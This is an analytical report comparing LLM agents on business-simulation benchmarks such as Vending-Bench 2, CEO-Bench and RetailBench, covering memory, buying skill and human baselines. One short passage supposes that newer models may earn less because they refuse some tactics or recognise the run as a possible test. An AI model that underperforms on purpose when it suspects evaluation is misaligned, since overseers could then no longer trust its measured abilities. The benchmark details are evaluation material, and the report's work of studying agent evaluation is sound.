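Their comparison doesn't support this broader claim. The harness starts deleting old text only when the window is full, so an agent that fails because it has lost something important should fail after that point. Seven of the nine models failed after their windows filled, three of them within six days. But deletion probably did not cause the failure in the run that ended with the FBI, because that run lasted about 18 days and Sonnet's window took 51 days to fill on average. The agent could also have misread the delivery date without forgetting anything.

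Nine averages are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, so the true relationship could be strong or even negative. The result depends largely on Gemini 2.0 Pro, and the correlation rises to 0.81 without it. That model's average and worst net worth are identical, which suggests that its figures come from a single run.

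Even a correlation of 0.81 would not show that memory caused the failures, because an agent that does little each day takes more simulated days both to fill its context window and to reach the limit of 2,000 messages. The averages also hide when individual runs failed. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average of 15 days of sales, for example, combines one successful run with four that failed within a few days.

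The test of window sizes, in which agents with more text did worse, used only GPT-4o mini. He et al. ran a similar test in YC-Bench with four newer models, keeping the latest 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns. GPT-5.4 did best with 20 turns. The other three earned the most with 30, and one of them, GPT-5.4 Mini, ended with more than twice the funds it had with 20. With only three runs per setting, the exact best setting is uncertain, but a moderate amount of extra history seems to help some models before it starts to do harm.

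In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the effect of taking more steps from the effect of reading a longer text. Nine models, most of them older, carried out up to 32 simple operations, such as updating several account balances. In one version they saw their whole history, and in another they took the same steps but saw only the recent history and a record of the current state. Each doubling of the number of operations cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and 50% with the shortened one.

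Mittal concludes that the number of steps, rather than the length of the text, causes the decline. But shortening the history also removed the model's earlier reasoning, so the result suggests that losing text does harm too. *Beyond the Leaderboard* cites a study in which web agents completed 40–50% of short tasks but less than 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history, even though the information they needed was still in the context window. Long text and lost text can therefore both cause failures, and a larger context window reduces the loss of text but adds to the problem of length.

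### Running a startup from notes

In YC-Bench, an agent runs a startup with eight employees and $200,000 for a simulated year. It accepts tasks from six clients, assigns employees to them and collects payment for those it finishes on time. As part of the test, the harness deletes the older conversation after 20 turns. The agent can keep notes only in a scratchpad, whose contents appear in its instructions on every turn. It therefore always sees its notes, whereas an agent in the first Vending-Bench could fail to look at them.

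About a third of the clients are dishonest. They offer attractive fees, but once the agent accepts a task, the amount of work at least triples. The agent then almost always misses the deadline, loses the payment and owes a penalty of 35% of the advertised fee. The agent can look up each client's successes and failures at any time, so the deletion doesn't erase the evidence. A note is still useful because it keeps the conclusion, such as a decision never to work for a certain client, visible to the model. Repeated work for the same honest client can halve the effort that later tasks require.

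He et al. ran 12 models three times each. Only five made a profit on average, and three of those finished with more than $1 million. The table shows six of the 12.

| Model | Average final funds | Notes per 100 turns | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 5.6 | 0 of 3 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 2.7 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | over $1 million | 10.6 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0.2 | 0 of 3 |
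| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 4.6 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 0.4 | 2 of 3 |

He et al. call note-keeping the strongest predictor of success. The three best models recorded which clients were dishonest and accepted far fewer of their tasks than the other models. In two-thirds of all runs, the notes never listed a client to avoid. But the best models also inspected more tasks before accepting them and took three to four times as many actions as the worst. Nobody ran the same model with and without the scratchpad for notes, so note-keeping may partly be a sign of a careful agent rather than the cause of its success.

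Two models in the table don't fit the pattern. Gemini 3 Flash hardly wrote any notes and repeated the same four commands every turn. It accepted 12 tasks from dishonest clients and failed them all, but it completed enough other work to make a profit. Sonnet 4.6 wrote nearly as many notes per turn as Opus, but it stopped updating them early in its runs and went bankrupt twice.

In one of its runs, Sonnet noted on turn 7 that it should take one task at a time and check that its staff could finish before the deadline. On turn 8 it accepted four tasks without inspecting them. Working on several tasks at once can make them all late. Suppose the staff can do 150 units of work a day, and four tasks each require 900 units within ten days of acceptance. If the agent accepts each task only after finishing the previous one, each takes six days and succeeds. If it accepts all four at once, each gets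 a quarter of the staff's time and would take 24 days, so all four fail. Over the whole run, Sonnet had seven tasks in progress on average and as many as 16 at once.

He et al. describe this as a gap between reasoning and execution. The benchmark's instructions may have contributed, because they tell the agent to run several tasks at once when possible, which contradicts Sonnet's rule. Grok 4.20 more clearly failed to act on a correct note. It recorded that its money was running out, then, with six days of funds left, accepted a task from a client for whom it had never completed one successfully. Opus 4.6 was much more consistent, but in one run it too accepted a task from a client it had blacklisted.

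The causes of bankruptcy are less certain than He and colleagues' summary suggests. It attributes 47% of bankruptcies to agents failing to identify dishonest clients, but the results list 14 bankruptcies in 36 runs, and no whole number of bankruptcies is 47% of 14. The figure may instead refer to failed tasks, which are the subject of the paper's detailed breakdown. Dishonest clients are the most common cause of failure there. Better notes about clients would not prevent all of these failures, because most models also failed many tasks by assigning unsuitable employees or spreading them too thinly, even though they could see how fast each employee worked.

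### What has changed since 2025

Agents still sometimes try to use stock that has not arrived, but this mistake does not have to end the business. On day 170 of one AutoVend run, Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites while an order was still on its way. It had seen that the warehouse held a total of 4,701 units, but had not checked whether they included the products it wanted. The simulation rejected all 49 requests. Kimi K3 then ended the day and waited for the delivery, which the agents of 2025 could also have done.

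Andon Labs reports that the top models on Vending-Bench 2 tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of declining performance. Better models probably account for much of this, but Vending-Bench 2 also provides better tools for notes and reminders than the original test, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the models themselves improved.

Steady work is also not yet the norm in other simulations. In MerchantBench, which dates from July 2026, Qwen3.7-Max and several other models became less active. In 13 of 15 AutoVend runs, net assets grew more slowly late in the run than early on, though changes in season and stock may explain some of the slowdown. The other trait Andon Labs finds in its top models is skill at buying stock cheaply, which an agent may lack even if it works steadily.

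## Why do agents that stay on task still earn very different amounts?

An agent can trade steadily for a year and still earn little. It may pay too much for its stock, offer too few products or leave its money idle. These weaknesses help explain the wide spread of results in Vending-Bench 2 and in four newer simulations, where some agents multiply their starting money and others only avoid bankruptcy.

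### A year of record scores

Gemini 3 Pro came first when Vending-Bench 2 appeared in November 2025, with an average final balance of $5,478, according to Sherwood News' *Gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning*. A year later the best score was three times as high.

| Record holder | Average final balance | Held the record in |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | June 2026 |
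| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | August 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | September 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | November 2026 |

The last figure comes from a short report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The record rose by about $917 a month on average, but unevenly. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by only $245, while GPT-6 Astra raised the record by $4,333.

Andon Labs fitted a straight line through the record holders up to GPT-6 Astra and found a rise of $822 a month. A line fitted the same way to the best Chinese models, which trailed by about 111 days, rose by $1,047 a month. At $822 a month, a 111-day lag amounts to about $3,000. The Chinese models would close that gap by $225 a month, so the lines would cross in October 2027. The record has moved unevenly, so that date is little more than a guess.

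Models from the same developer also differ greatly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports an average balance of $35 for Grok 4.3 and $10,537 for Grok 4.7. Running costs differ too. GPT-6 Sol earned $14,428, or 93% of GPT-6 Astra's balance, but a simulated year cost $104 in fees to the model's provider, compared with $810 for Astra. Subtracting these fees would shrink Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381.

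### Where the money goes

A simple account of the final balance helps to show why skill at buying cheaply, which Andon Labs finds in its high earners, matters so much:

final cash = starting cash + units sold × (shelf price − purchase price) − cost of unsold goods − fees and other losses

The number of units sold depends on how many products the machine offers, how many days each one is in stock and how fast it sells.

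Suppose an agent sells six products that behave like the invented can from the section on vending machines. It buys them at $0.90 a unit and sells 6 units of each a day at a shelf price of $2.00. It never runs out and has nothing left on the last day. It sells 13,140 units, makes $1.10 on each, pays $730 in fees and finishes with $14,224. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Final cash | Loss |
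|---|---|---|
| None | $14,224 | – |
| Pays 40% more for stock ($1.26) | $9,494 | 33% |
| Offers four products instead of six | $9,406 | 34% |
| Charges $1.50 instead of $2.00 | $10,611 | 25% |
| Has an empty machine for 73 days | $11,333 | 20% |
| Has 2,000 unsold units at the end | $12,424 | 13% |

A coherent agent can make all five mistakes. It can accept a wholesaler's first quote, record the price correctly and reorder at that price all year. It can stay with the same four products because they sell well. It can keep a low shelf price because customers keep buying, or rely on one good supplier until that supplier closes. And it can follow a sound restocking rule into the last week, when the goods no longer have time to sell.

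The mistakes also make one another worse. An agent that made all five would have a margin of only $0.24 a unit, so the cost of its unsold goods would exceed everything it had earned, and it would run out of money before the end of the year.

The 40% in the table comes from a real case. According to 新智元, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5.2 paid about 40% more for the same goods. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Fable 5.2 finished in 12th place with $9,628. The invented agent's similar balance is partly a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but it shows that overpaying by this much could account for most of the gap to the top. Andon Labs also mentions poor memory and says that reluctance to take risks is only part of the explanation.

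Small orders tie up less cash and leave less to write off if a product does not sell. But in this example, the bulk discount is large enough to make up for a lot of waste. A bulk order of 500 cans at $0.90 costs $450, which would buy only 357 cans at $1.26, so the agent could throw away 140 of the 500 and still have more to sell. The lower price also lets the agent buy more stock in the first weeks, when cash is shortest. The opening $500 buys 555 cans at $0.90 but only 396 at $1.26.

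An agent that overpays can recover some of the loss by charging more. With a purchase price of $1.26, raising the shelf price from $2.00 to $2.30 brings in another $867 over the year, less than a fifth of what the agent lost by overpaying.

Sherwood News reports that Andon Labs gave the same explanation for the first record. Gemini 3 Pro could roughly estimate what a wholesaler should charge, and it kept bargaining or looking for other suppliers until it got a reasonable offer, whereas GPT-5.1 was too trusting. The models also differ in many other ways, so a firmer test would give one model the same goods at two different prices and compare the final balances.

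### Cheap goods, poor goods and too few sales

The published demand formula for Vending-Bench contains no term for quality, so stocking cheaper, lower-quality drinks doesn't reduce sales. In RetailBench, the simulated supermarket from the previous section, each of the 96 products has five possible suppliers, and one with low prices may sell poor goods, which bring returns and bad reviews that reduce later sales. The agent can look up prices but has to infer quality from reviews and return rates.

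In Zhang and colleagues' RetailBench runs, the models chose the cheapest supplier 56% of the time and the best one 21.5% of the time. A random choice among five suppliers would pick the best one 20% of the time.

The supermarket starts with 30,000 in cash, pays 600 a day in rent and can display 40 products at once. Its products, prices and sales patterns come from the records of a real grocery chain, Dominick's. Zhang and colleagues report each model's best run. The stores run by four of the seven models closed after 58 to 73 days. The table compares the other three models with a hand-written policy that could read hidden data.

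| | Days open | Final net worth | Units sold | Share returned | Earned per unit before rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 180 | 24,351 | 136,405 | 6.5% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 180 | 10,121 | 164,417 | 8.6% | 0.54 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 130 | 792 | 86,214 | 12.3% | 0.57 |
| Hand-written policy | 180 | 131,510 | 267,998 | 2.0% | 0.78 |

Two models, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5, kept the store open to the end, and both finished with less money than they started with. The last column shows each store's result before rent, divided by the number of units sold. DeepSeek sold a fifth more units than GPT-5.5 but made much less on each one. GPT-5.5 made nearly as much per unit as the hand-written policy but earned less overall because it sold only half as many. Better bargaining would help DeepSeek more than GPT-5.5, which mainly needed more customers.

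Zhang and colleagues describe three recurring failures. The first is acting without the relevant facts. GPT-5.5 checked all the necessary kinds of information before 97% of its orders and price changes, while Grok 4.3 never checked them all.

The second failure is that agents rely on whatever is easiest to see, such as a supplier's price. They also set poor shelf prices. Of the agents, GPT-5.5 came closest to the estimated best prices but was 18% away on average, compared with 2% for the hand-written policy.

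The third is that the agents had no lasting policy for the whole store. They dealt with only a few products a day and overlooked 33% to 88% of the products that were selling fastest or had run out. Occasional shortages alone probably did little damage, since the hand-written policy also ran short of at least one product on 122 of its 180 days, compared with 137 for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5's run suggests that an agent can look up nearly everything and still make bad decisions. But the three measures only describe what went wrong in selected runs. Zhang and colleagues did not correct one failure at a time to see how much money each had cost.

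Good buying did not guarantee high profits in E-Commerce Bench either. The agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online stores for a simulated year. Fan and colleagues took the 6,886 products and 576 suppliers from data on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Tmall, and programmed about a quarter of the suppliers to turn fraudulent. They ran 18 models five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, yet its profit was average. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 16th at avoiding fraud but earned the most, averaging ¥1.43 million, about 14 times its starting money.

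Opus 4.7 may have traded too little. It finished the year in 432 turns, just over one a day, while Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628. The number of turns is only a rough measure of activity, because one turn can contain a dozen tool calls. Bargaining also uses up trading time, since a message takes 30 minutes of a ten-hour day whether it goes to one supplier or ten.

The two simulations also reward different things. A vending machine with 12 slots can sell only a limited amount, so the profit on each unit matters a lot. An agent with four stores and thousands of possible products can sell much more, and the extra sales can outweigh a few bad deals or even some money lost to fraud.

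### Surviving without growing

In *CEO-Bench*, an agent runs a software company called NovaMind for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the score is the cash left at the end. The agent sets subscription prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and negotiates with large customers. It does this by writing programs that call 34 tools and query the company's database.

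The simulated market contains 26 groups of customers. A customer subscribes if the product is better than the minimum quality they accept at that price, and may leave if it stops meeting that standard. The agent cannot see these minimums and has to infer them from sales, cancellations and complaints on a simulated social network. It pays for advertising and development immediately, but the revenue may arrive weeks later. Competitors also keep raising the quality that customers expect.

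*CEO-Bench* tested 16 models in three runs each. The company went bankrupt in 25 of the 48 runs, and four models failed every time. The other 12 finished at least one run, but only three ended any run with more than the $1 million they started with. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. A fixed set of rules that used no language model reached $15.8 million, with settings chosen by trying many combinations.

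Three models never went bankrupt: Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6. But even their best runs lost most of their money, ending with $365,000, $75,000 and $44,000. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in two of its three runs and made $11.3 million in the other. Even with both failures counted as zero, its average would be $3.8 million, about ten times Qwen's best result, though an owner with only one company might still prefer Qwen because it never went bankrupt.

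A steady policy can lead to a poor result, as it did for Opus 4.7. The model repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should spend less, wait and protect the cash. In its best run, it followed that advice to the end and finished with $71,000. Fable 5, by contrast, kept changing its plan until late in the run.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both ended their best runs with no customers. Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base and lost all of it around the middle of the simulation, while GPT-5.6 Sol wound its base down to nothing by day 420. Letting the customer base run down can be sensible because only cash counts. But Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week and finished with more cash than either of them. Its company would also have had some value if the simulation had continued past day 500.

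Agents can also lose money through caution in Business Arena, where Pan and colleagues charge the agent's wholesale shop a fixed overhead every day, so idle money gradually disappears. Buying too much stock loses money as well, because stored goods incur fees and unsold stock is valued at a discount at the end. The agent must get official approval before selling in a new market, or it faces large fines. Of all the runs by 15 models, 51% lost money, and only four models kept their starting capital intact in every run.

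Some successful models charged high prices and sold less, while others relied on low margins and fast turnover. Both approaches can work, as they do among real traders, so a single measure such as average margin would misjudge some of the good agents. The weaker models left capital unused, gave away their margin or broke the rules on approvals.

### Do agents improve with practice?

E-Commerce Bench directly tests whether agents learn over a year of trading. Fan and colleagues looked at 8,647 cases in which an agent bought an item again from the same honest supplier. Fixed rules decide what each supplier will accept, so an agent that had learned how a supplier bargains should be able to negotiate a lower price on later orders. They found no clear sign of this in 16 of the 18 models. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview improved the most and also earned the most of any openly available model, ¥416,252, though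 Fan and several colleagues work for the team that makes it.

The measure may underrate good bargainers. An agent that negotiates a price close to the supplier's minimum on its first order has little room to improve, so its later prices stay flat. Comparing each price with the lowest one the supplier would have accepted would distinguish this agent from one whose prices stay flat because it learned nothing.

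In *CEO-Bench*, agents have to keep learning as the market changes. When its developers removed the competitor, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best models were also better at working out facts that the simulation hides. For example, each group of customers responds best to one of five advertising channels, so choosing at random would put 20% of the money in the best channel. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 beat that share, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell below it.

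The stronger models also forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately, even in the first month. They were also more willing to develop features for particular groups of customers, which competitors are slower to copy. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on such features, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20. With so few models, it is hard to tell whether each of these habits made money or simply accompanies general ability.

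### How much was there to earn?

An agent may finish with a low balance because it missed chances to make money or because its market offered few. Suppose two agents each finish with $100,000, but the best known strategy would have produced a final balance of $120,000 in the first agent's market and $400,000 in the second's. The first agent reached 83% of the best known result, and the second reached 25%.

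In Business Arena, Pan and colleagues wrote trading strategies as ordinary programs that used only information the agents could also obtain, and ran them in the same market. The strongest strategy estimates the demand for each product and the profit from each way of selling it. It repeatedly updates these estimates from public information, its sales and its stock, and uses them to set prices, advertising and new orders together.

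The models' average final net worth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488, a ninefold difference. The strongest written strategy earned more than twice the best model's average, so even that model earned less than half of what was possible, and its share would be smaller still if a better strategy exists. Pan and colleagues trace each agent's gains and losses to individual decisions, such as buying goods that never sold or cutting a price so far that it eliminated the profit margin.

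They also checked that the score rewards good management by comparing the intended use of each part of the simulation with neglect or misuse of it. If an agent could ignore its customers and do just as well, a high balance would be weak evidence of business skill.

A shorter version of *CEO-Bench* shows why such a reference is useful. It lasted only 50 days, and every model tested still ended with less than its starting cash. The agents' difficulties may have little to do with the length of the task, or a company that has to find its first customers may need more than 50 days to recover what it spent on them. It is hard to tell which without knowing what a good strategy could earn in that time.

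### One ability or several?

If these simulations measured one general ability to run a business, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Vending-Bench 2 and *CEO-Bench* have several models in common.

| Model | Vending-Bench 2, average | *CEO-Bench*, best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $71,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $11.3 million |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $54,000 |
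| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $33,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | less than Opus 4.7 | $12.6 million |

The first four models rank in the same order in both columns, except that the top two are swapped. But four models would agree this closely by chance one time in six, and three of them lost more than 90% of their money in *CEO-Bench*, so their order there means little. Fable 5 is an exception to the pattern, because it made 179 times as much as Opus 4.7 in *CEO-Bench* but less than Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench 2, however long Andon Labs let it reason.

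Other results also conflict across benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro kept its supermarket open for the full 180 days in RetailBench but went bankrupt within 160 days in every CEO-Bench run. Kimi K2.6 finished all three of its CEO-Bench runs, but its RetailBench supermarket closed after 130 days.

An agent's particular skills may carry over from one simulation to another better than its total earnings do. Opus 4.7 bargained better than any other model in E-Commerce Bench and once held the record in Vending-Bench 2, where purchase prices matter most. It did badly in *CEO-Bench*, which has no suppliers to bargain with and rewards programming and data analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol did well in both E-Commerce Bench and *CEO-Bench*, which leave room for a business to grow far beyond its starting size. This explanation fits the results, but it is based on only two models.

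The harness, meaning the software around the model, also complicates the comparison. *CEO-Bench* wipes the agent's history every simulated week, except for its instructions and a file of notes. When Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the programming tools Claude Code and Codex instead, both took far fewer turns per simulated day and earned less. Some of the disagreement between simulations may therefore come from their harnesses. Running the same models through all the simulations with one harness would help to settle this.

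A model that is more capable in general can earn less. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the leaders of Epoch AI's index of general capability, yet Fable 5.2 came only 12th in Vending-Bench 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, about $1,950 less than the older Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 earned only $5,422. More reasoning does not always raise earnings either. Claude Opus 4.8 earned much more when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High".

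These reversals do not necessarily mean that the newer models are worse at business. A model may be able to negotiate hard or place a large order but not do so, because it is cautious, refuses certain tactics or identifies the situation as a possible test. The final balance does not show whether an agent was unable to get a better price or did not try.

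## Which humans, or which rule, should agents be compared with?

A final balance also doesn't show whether the agent did well. The Vending-Bench 2 record of $16,484 is 33 times the starting balance, but about a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks a strong strategy could earn. Nobody has published a human score to compare it with.

### One person, five hours

The original Vending-Bench has a *human baseline*, the score of one or more people on the same task under stated conditions. Backlund and Petersson had one person take the model's place for five hours, typing messages and choosing tools in a chat window. The person knew nothing about the task beyond the instructions the models also received. They reached day 67, sold 344 items and finished with a net worth of $844.05. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini had a higher average net worth.

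The person bargained with suppliers, tried a wide range of products to find out what sold, and looked up sales statistics with the search engine. They kept suppliers' addresses and account numbers in the scratchpad. Unlike Sonnet, they did not notice that sales were higher on certain days.

The person ran out of hours while most agents ran out of messages, so they traded for different numbers of days. The published averages imply that Sonnet's runs lasted about 124 days and o3-mini's about 107. Sonnet gained about $14 per simulated day, the person $5.14 and o3-mini $3.80. Although o3-mini finished with a higher net worth than the person, it gained less per day. Daily gain is also an imperfect measure, because a business earns little while its owner is looking for suppliers, and those weeks take up a larger share of a short run. The person was still selling when the session ended and would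 probably have earned more with extra days.

A single score is also not enough to estimate how much people's results vary. The usual estimate of variance divides the sum of squared differences from the average by the number of scores minus one, which is zero divided by zero when there is only one score.

Backlund and Petersson nevertheless expect people to vary much less than the models. Their main evidence is that their one human player thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they played. But that player had played only once, and had succeeded. Even if half of all players went bankrupt, a single player would have a 50% chance of staying solvent. If *n* players all stay solvent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the bankruptcy rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 95% for one player, 26% for ten and 5% for 59.

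The forecast may still be right, for a reason unrelated to skill. Fees for 67 days total only $134, so a player could hardly go bankrupt in five hours without spending most of the other $366 on stock that didn't sell. Players who avoid bankruptcy could still get very different results, since one might finish with $600 and another with $2,000.

The person's score is also higher than every model's lowest score, but Backlund and Petersson point out that each model had five runs, and so five chances of a low score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five averages 1.16 standard deviations below the mean.

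### Who has played since?

*CEO-Bench* says its agent faces the same challenges as a human running the company, but its results include no human player. Business Arena and RetailBench also compare their agents with written rules instead of people.

Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) tested people in *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)*. They criticise Vending-Bench for having only one human participant, but they also call it saturated, "with LLMs outperforming humans". One newcomer's score can't establish that. In MAPs, the player builds rides and shops, hires staff and manages a park for 50 days on easy or 100 on medium. People see a graphical display, while the models read a text description with the same information. Expert players scored 11.4 times as high as the agents on easy and 15.3 times as high on medium.

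Those ratios may overstate the gap between agents and a typical expert, because they seem to compare agents with the best human play. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report that the best model reached 8.8% of the "human upper bound", which is the same ratio as 11.4 to one. The standard agent could also see only its last five states and actions, while people could remember the whole game. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also about a year old.

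### Hundreds of players in another game

Several hundred people have played the beer game in the experiments described earlier. Their results show how much players differ and how badly the worst ones do, but they can't serve as a human baseline for vending simulations, because beer-game players don't set prices or bargain. Even within supply-chain games, results depend on who plays and under what conditions.

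Most players were students. Long and colleagues defend using them by citing three studies in which students and managers got comparable results. One of these, Croson and Donohue's 2006 study, can't isolate the effect of work experience because the two groups also differed in pay and in familiarity with the game.

Language models and human players are hard to match on practice. People in these experiments usually play once. A model begins each run with no memory of earlier ones, but its training data probably included descriptions of the beer game and its best policy, so it is not equivalent to either a beginner or a practised player.

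The number of people sharing a position can also matter, because a pair who discuss every order may play differently from one person. Long and colleagues used records from 12 groups with more than 100 students in total. If each group ran one supply chain with four positions, about two students shared each position.

Long and colleagues report that their best agents cut costs by up to 80% compared with the students. Those agents had tuned prompts, shared data and limits on their orders, while the students appear to have played the ordinary game. The 80% therefore measures the effect of the model combined with this setup, not the model alone. It also depends on which student average is used. If it refers to the mean of $3,207, the agents' cost was about $640, which is 63% below the median team's $1,735.

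Amar plans a closer comparison for MANGO Arena, with student teams playing in class under the agents' rules and with the same disruptions.

### The best possible score

The maximum possible profit would show how much more an agent could have earned, but these markets are too complicated for anyone to calculate it exactly. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 a year in Vending-Bench 2. To reach that, the machine would have to make about $173 a day before the fee. At the invented can's margin of $1.10, that means selling 157 units a day, or 13 from each of the 12 slots. Outsiders can't see the demand figures that determine whether customers would buy that many.

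The $63,000 is an estimate of what a strategy could earn, and no skilled person has earned it in a published run. Epoch AI still repeats the estimate and concludes that top models capture only a small fraction of "skilled-human performance".

Human performance can be well below the maximum. According to Epoch AI's listing, agents in *Blueprint-Bench 2*, another Andon Labs test, produce floor plans and receive 0 for a random result and 1 for a perfect one. People scored about 0.59 on part of the test. An agent that scored 0.60 on the same part would match them but still be far from perfect.

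The estimate in *CEO-Bench* is much looser. Its developers add up what the company would earn if it reached all 26 groups of customers, charged each the highest price it would accept and kept nearly everyone at every renewal. They then subtract costs and multiply by 0.49 to allow for delays, slow negotiations and customers lost through support problems:

0.49 × ($1 million starting cash + $6,690 million revenue − $2,165 million costs) ≈ $2.2 billion

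The plan behind this sum starts $9.2 million of research projects on the first day, when the company has $1 million. The developers call the result an approximate calculation of headroom, not a demonstrated strategy. Claude Fable 5's best run reached 0.6% of that sum. The best known strategy in *CEO-Bench* earned $15.8 million, so the true maximum could be anywhere from that amount to about 140 times as much.

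### A simple rule

A fixed rule shows what an agent could earn without judgement or adaptation. The rule that made $15.8 million in *CEO-Bench* sets its prices once, at $12, $25 and $55 for three subscription plans, and sells to a single group of customers. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising. It adjusts computing capacity to recent use and does no market research. In its best run, Fable 5 earned 80% as much as this rule.

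The rule had two advantages over the agents. Its developers tried 24 combinations of settings in the same simulated market that the agents faced, each over the full 500 days, and reported the best one. This gave them 12,000 days of practice, while an agent starts each run with none. The rule also reads from the simulator's table which advertising channel works best for its customers, while agents have to infer this from their sales. In a fairer test, developers would choose the settings in one set of markets and report results from another, and the rule would have no access to the table. Until then, the result shows that a simple plan can succeed in this market, but not that an agent should have found it on the first attempt.

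Pan and colleagues' strategies for Business Arena had no access to hidden data. This matters less than it might seem, because a program that estimated demand from public evidence ranked the opportunities almost exactly as the hidden data did (correlation 0.97). However, people who know how the market works wrote the strategies, and that knowledge is itself an advantage.

Publishing several strategies helps, because the strongest may be exceptional and make a model look weaker than a typical one would. Pan and colleagues list six, which finished with $127,000 to $436,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, averaged $188,000, which is less than half the top strategy's result but more than four of the six made. The two strategies that beat it bought 52 and 26 different products, while Gemini bought seven.

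Comparing agents with a deliberately bad rule is also informative. A shop that bought only the cheapest products but otherwise traded competently finished with $80,433 on average. Six of the 15 models averaged less. The comparison is rough because the rule's average covers ten versions of the market, while the models' averages cover only one.

Zhang and colleagues' rule for RetailBench uses hidden data, so it is best understood as an estimate of what a very well-informed manager could earn. An agent without that data might be unable to match the rule, however well it reasoned.

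### An agent that does nothing

The score for doing nothing is easy to calculate when the fixed costs are public. Business Arena gives the agent $80,000 and charges $200 a day for 30 days, so a shop that never opened would end with about $74,000. Six of the 15 models averaged less than that, so their trading lost money on average.

In RetailBench, an idle store with 30,000 in cash and a rent of 600 a day runs out of money on day 50. The four weakest models' stores didn't last much longer, closing after 58 to 73 days. GPT-5.5 lost money overall, but it did better compared with the idle store than its final balance suggests, because its trading earned about 102,000 before rent of 108,000.

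In the original Vending-Bench, the clock moves only when the agent uses a tool, so an agent that never used one would pay no fees and keep its $500. Four of the nine models averaged less than that.

*CEO-Bench* does not report a score for an agent that does nothing. A company with no customers would finish ahead of the best runs of 13 of the 16 models if its fixed costs stayed below about $1,270 a day.

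| Simulation | Starting money | Doing nothing | Best agent | Best written rule | Estimated maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | $500 | bankrupt soon after day 260 | $16,484 (average) | – | $63,000 |
| *CEO-Bench* | $1 million | – | $12.6 million (best run) | $15.8 million | $2.2 billion |
| Business Arena | $80,000 | $74,000 | $188,488 (average) | $436,195 | – |
| RetailBench | 30,000 | bankrupt on day 50 | 24,351 (best run) | 131,510 (with hidden data) | – |

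An idle score also makes it possible to correct for money the agent already had:

share of the available gain = (agent − idle) ÷ (reference − idle)

In Business Arena, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average final net worth is 43% of the best strategy's, or 32% if both are measured as gains over the idle score.

### What a sound human baseline would need

None of these yardsticks shows whether an agent could do a person's job, so a vending simulation still needs human players. The choice of players should depend on the question. Someone deciding whether to replace a shop manager needs scores from people who have run small retail businesses, but newcomers are enough to test whether the task is easy for an untrained person. A study could include both groups and report their scores separately.

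About 60 people per group would be a reasonable target. In Long and colleagues' student teams, the standard deviation of costs was about 93% of the average. At that level of variation, estimating the average to within 25% at 95% confidence takes roughly (1.96 × 0.93 ÷ 0.25)², or 53, independent results. A few extreme scores would make the estimate less precise. As calculated above, if 59 players all stayed solvent, the plausible bankruptcy rate would be at most 5%.

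People and agents should trade for the same number of simulated days in the same markets, with the same suppliers and events. Both need the same information and the same possible actions, but people should get a display designed for them, as in Mini Amusement Parks, instead of a chat window. If the agent can store notes and run code, people should have a notebook and a spreadsheet.

The main expense is the players' time. At the original player's pace, a simulated year would take about 27 hours, spread over several days. Sixty people would need over 1,600 hours, which at $30 an hour comes to about $49,000. By comparison, five runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $4,000. A cheaper study could stop both people and agents after 90 simulated days, but it would miss problems that appear later in the year.

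Human players should receive a fixed wage and a bonus that rises with their final balance. A prize only for the winner, like the pot in Sterman's beer games, can encourage gambling, because a player who finishes second gets no more than one who goes bankrupt.

Each person should play at least twice, with new products and suppliers in the second game so that they can reuse their skills but not remembered prices. The first game is the better comparison for an agent that starts fresh, and the second for one that carries over notes from earlier runs. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave their models this kind of practice, with 100 simulated days to experiment and write notes for the real test.

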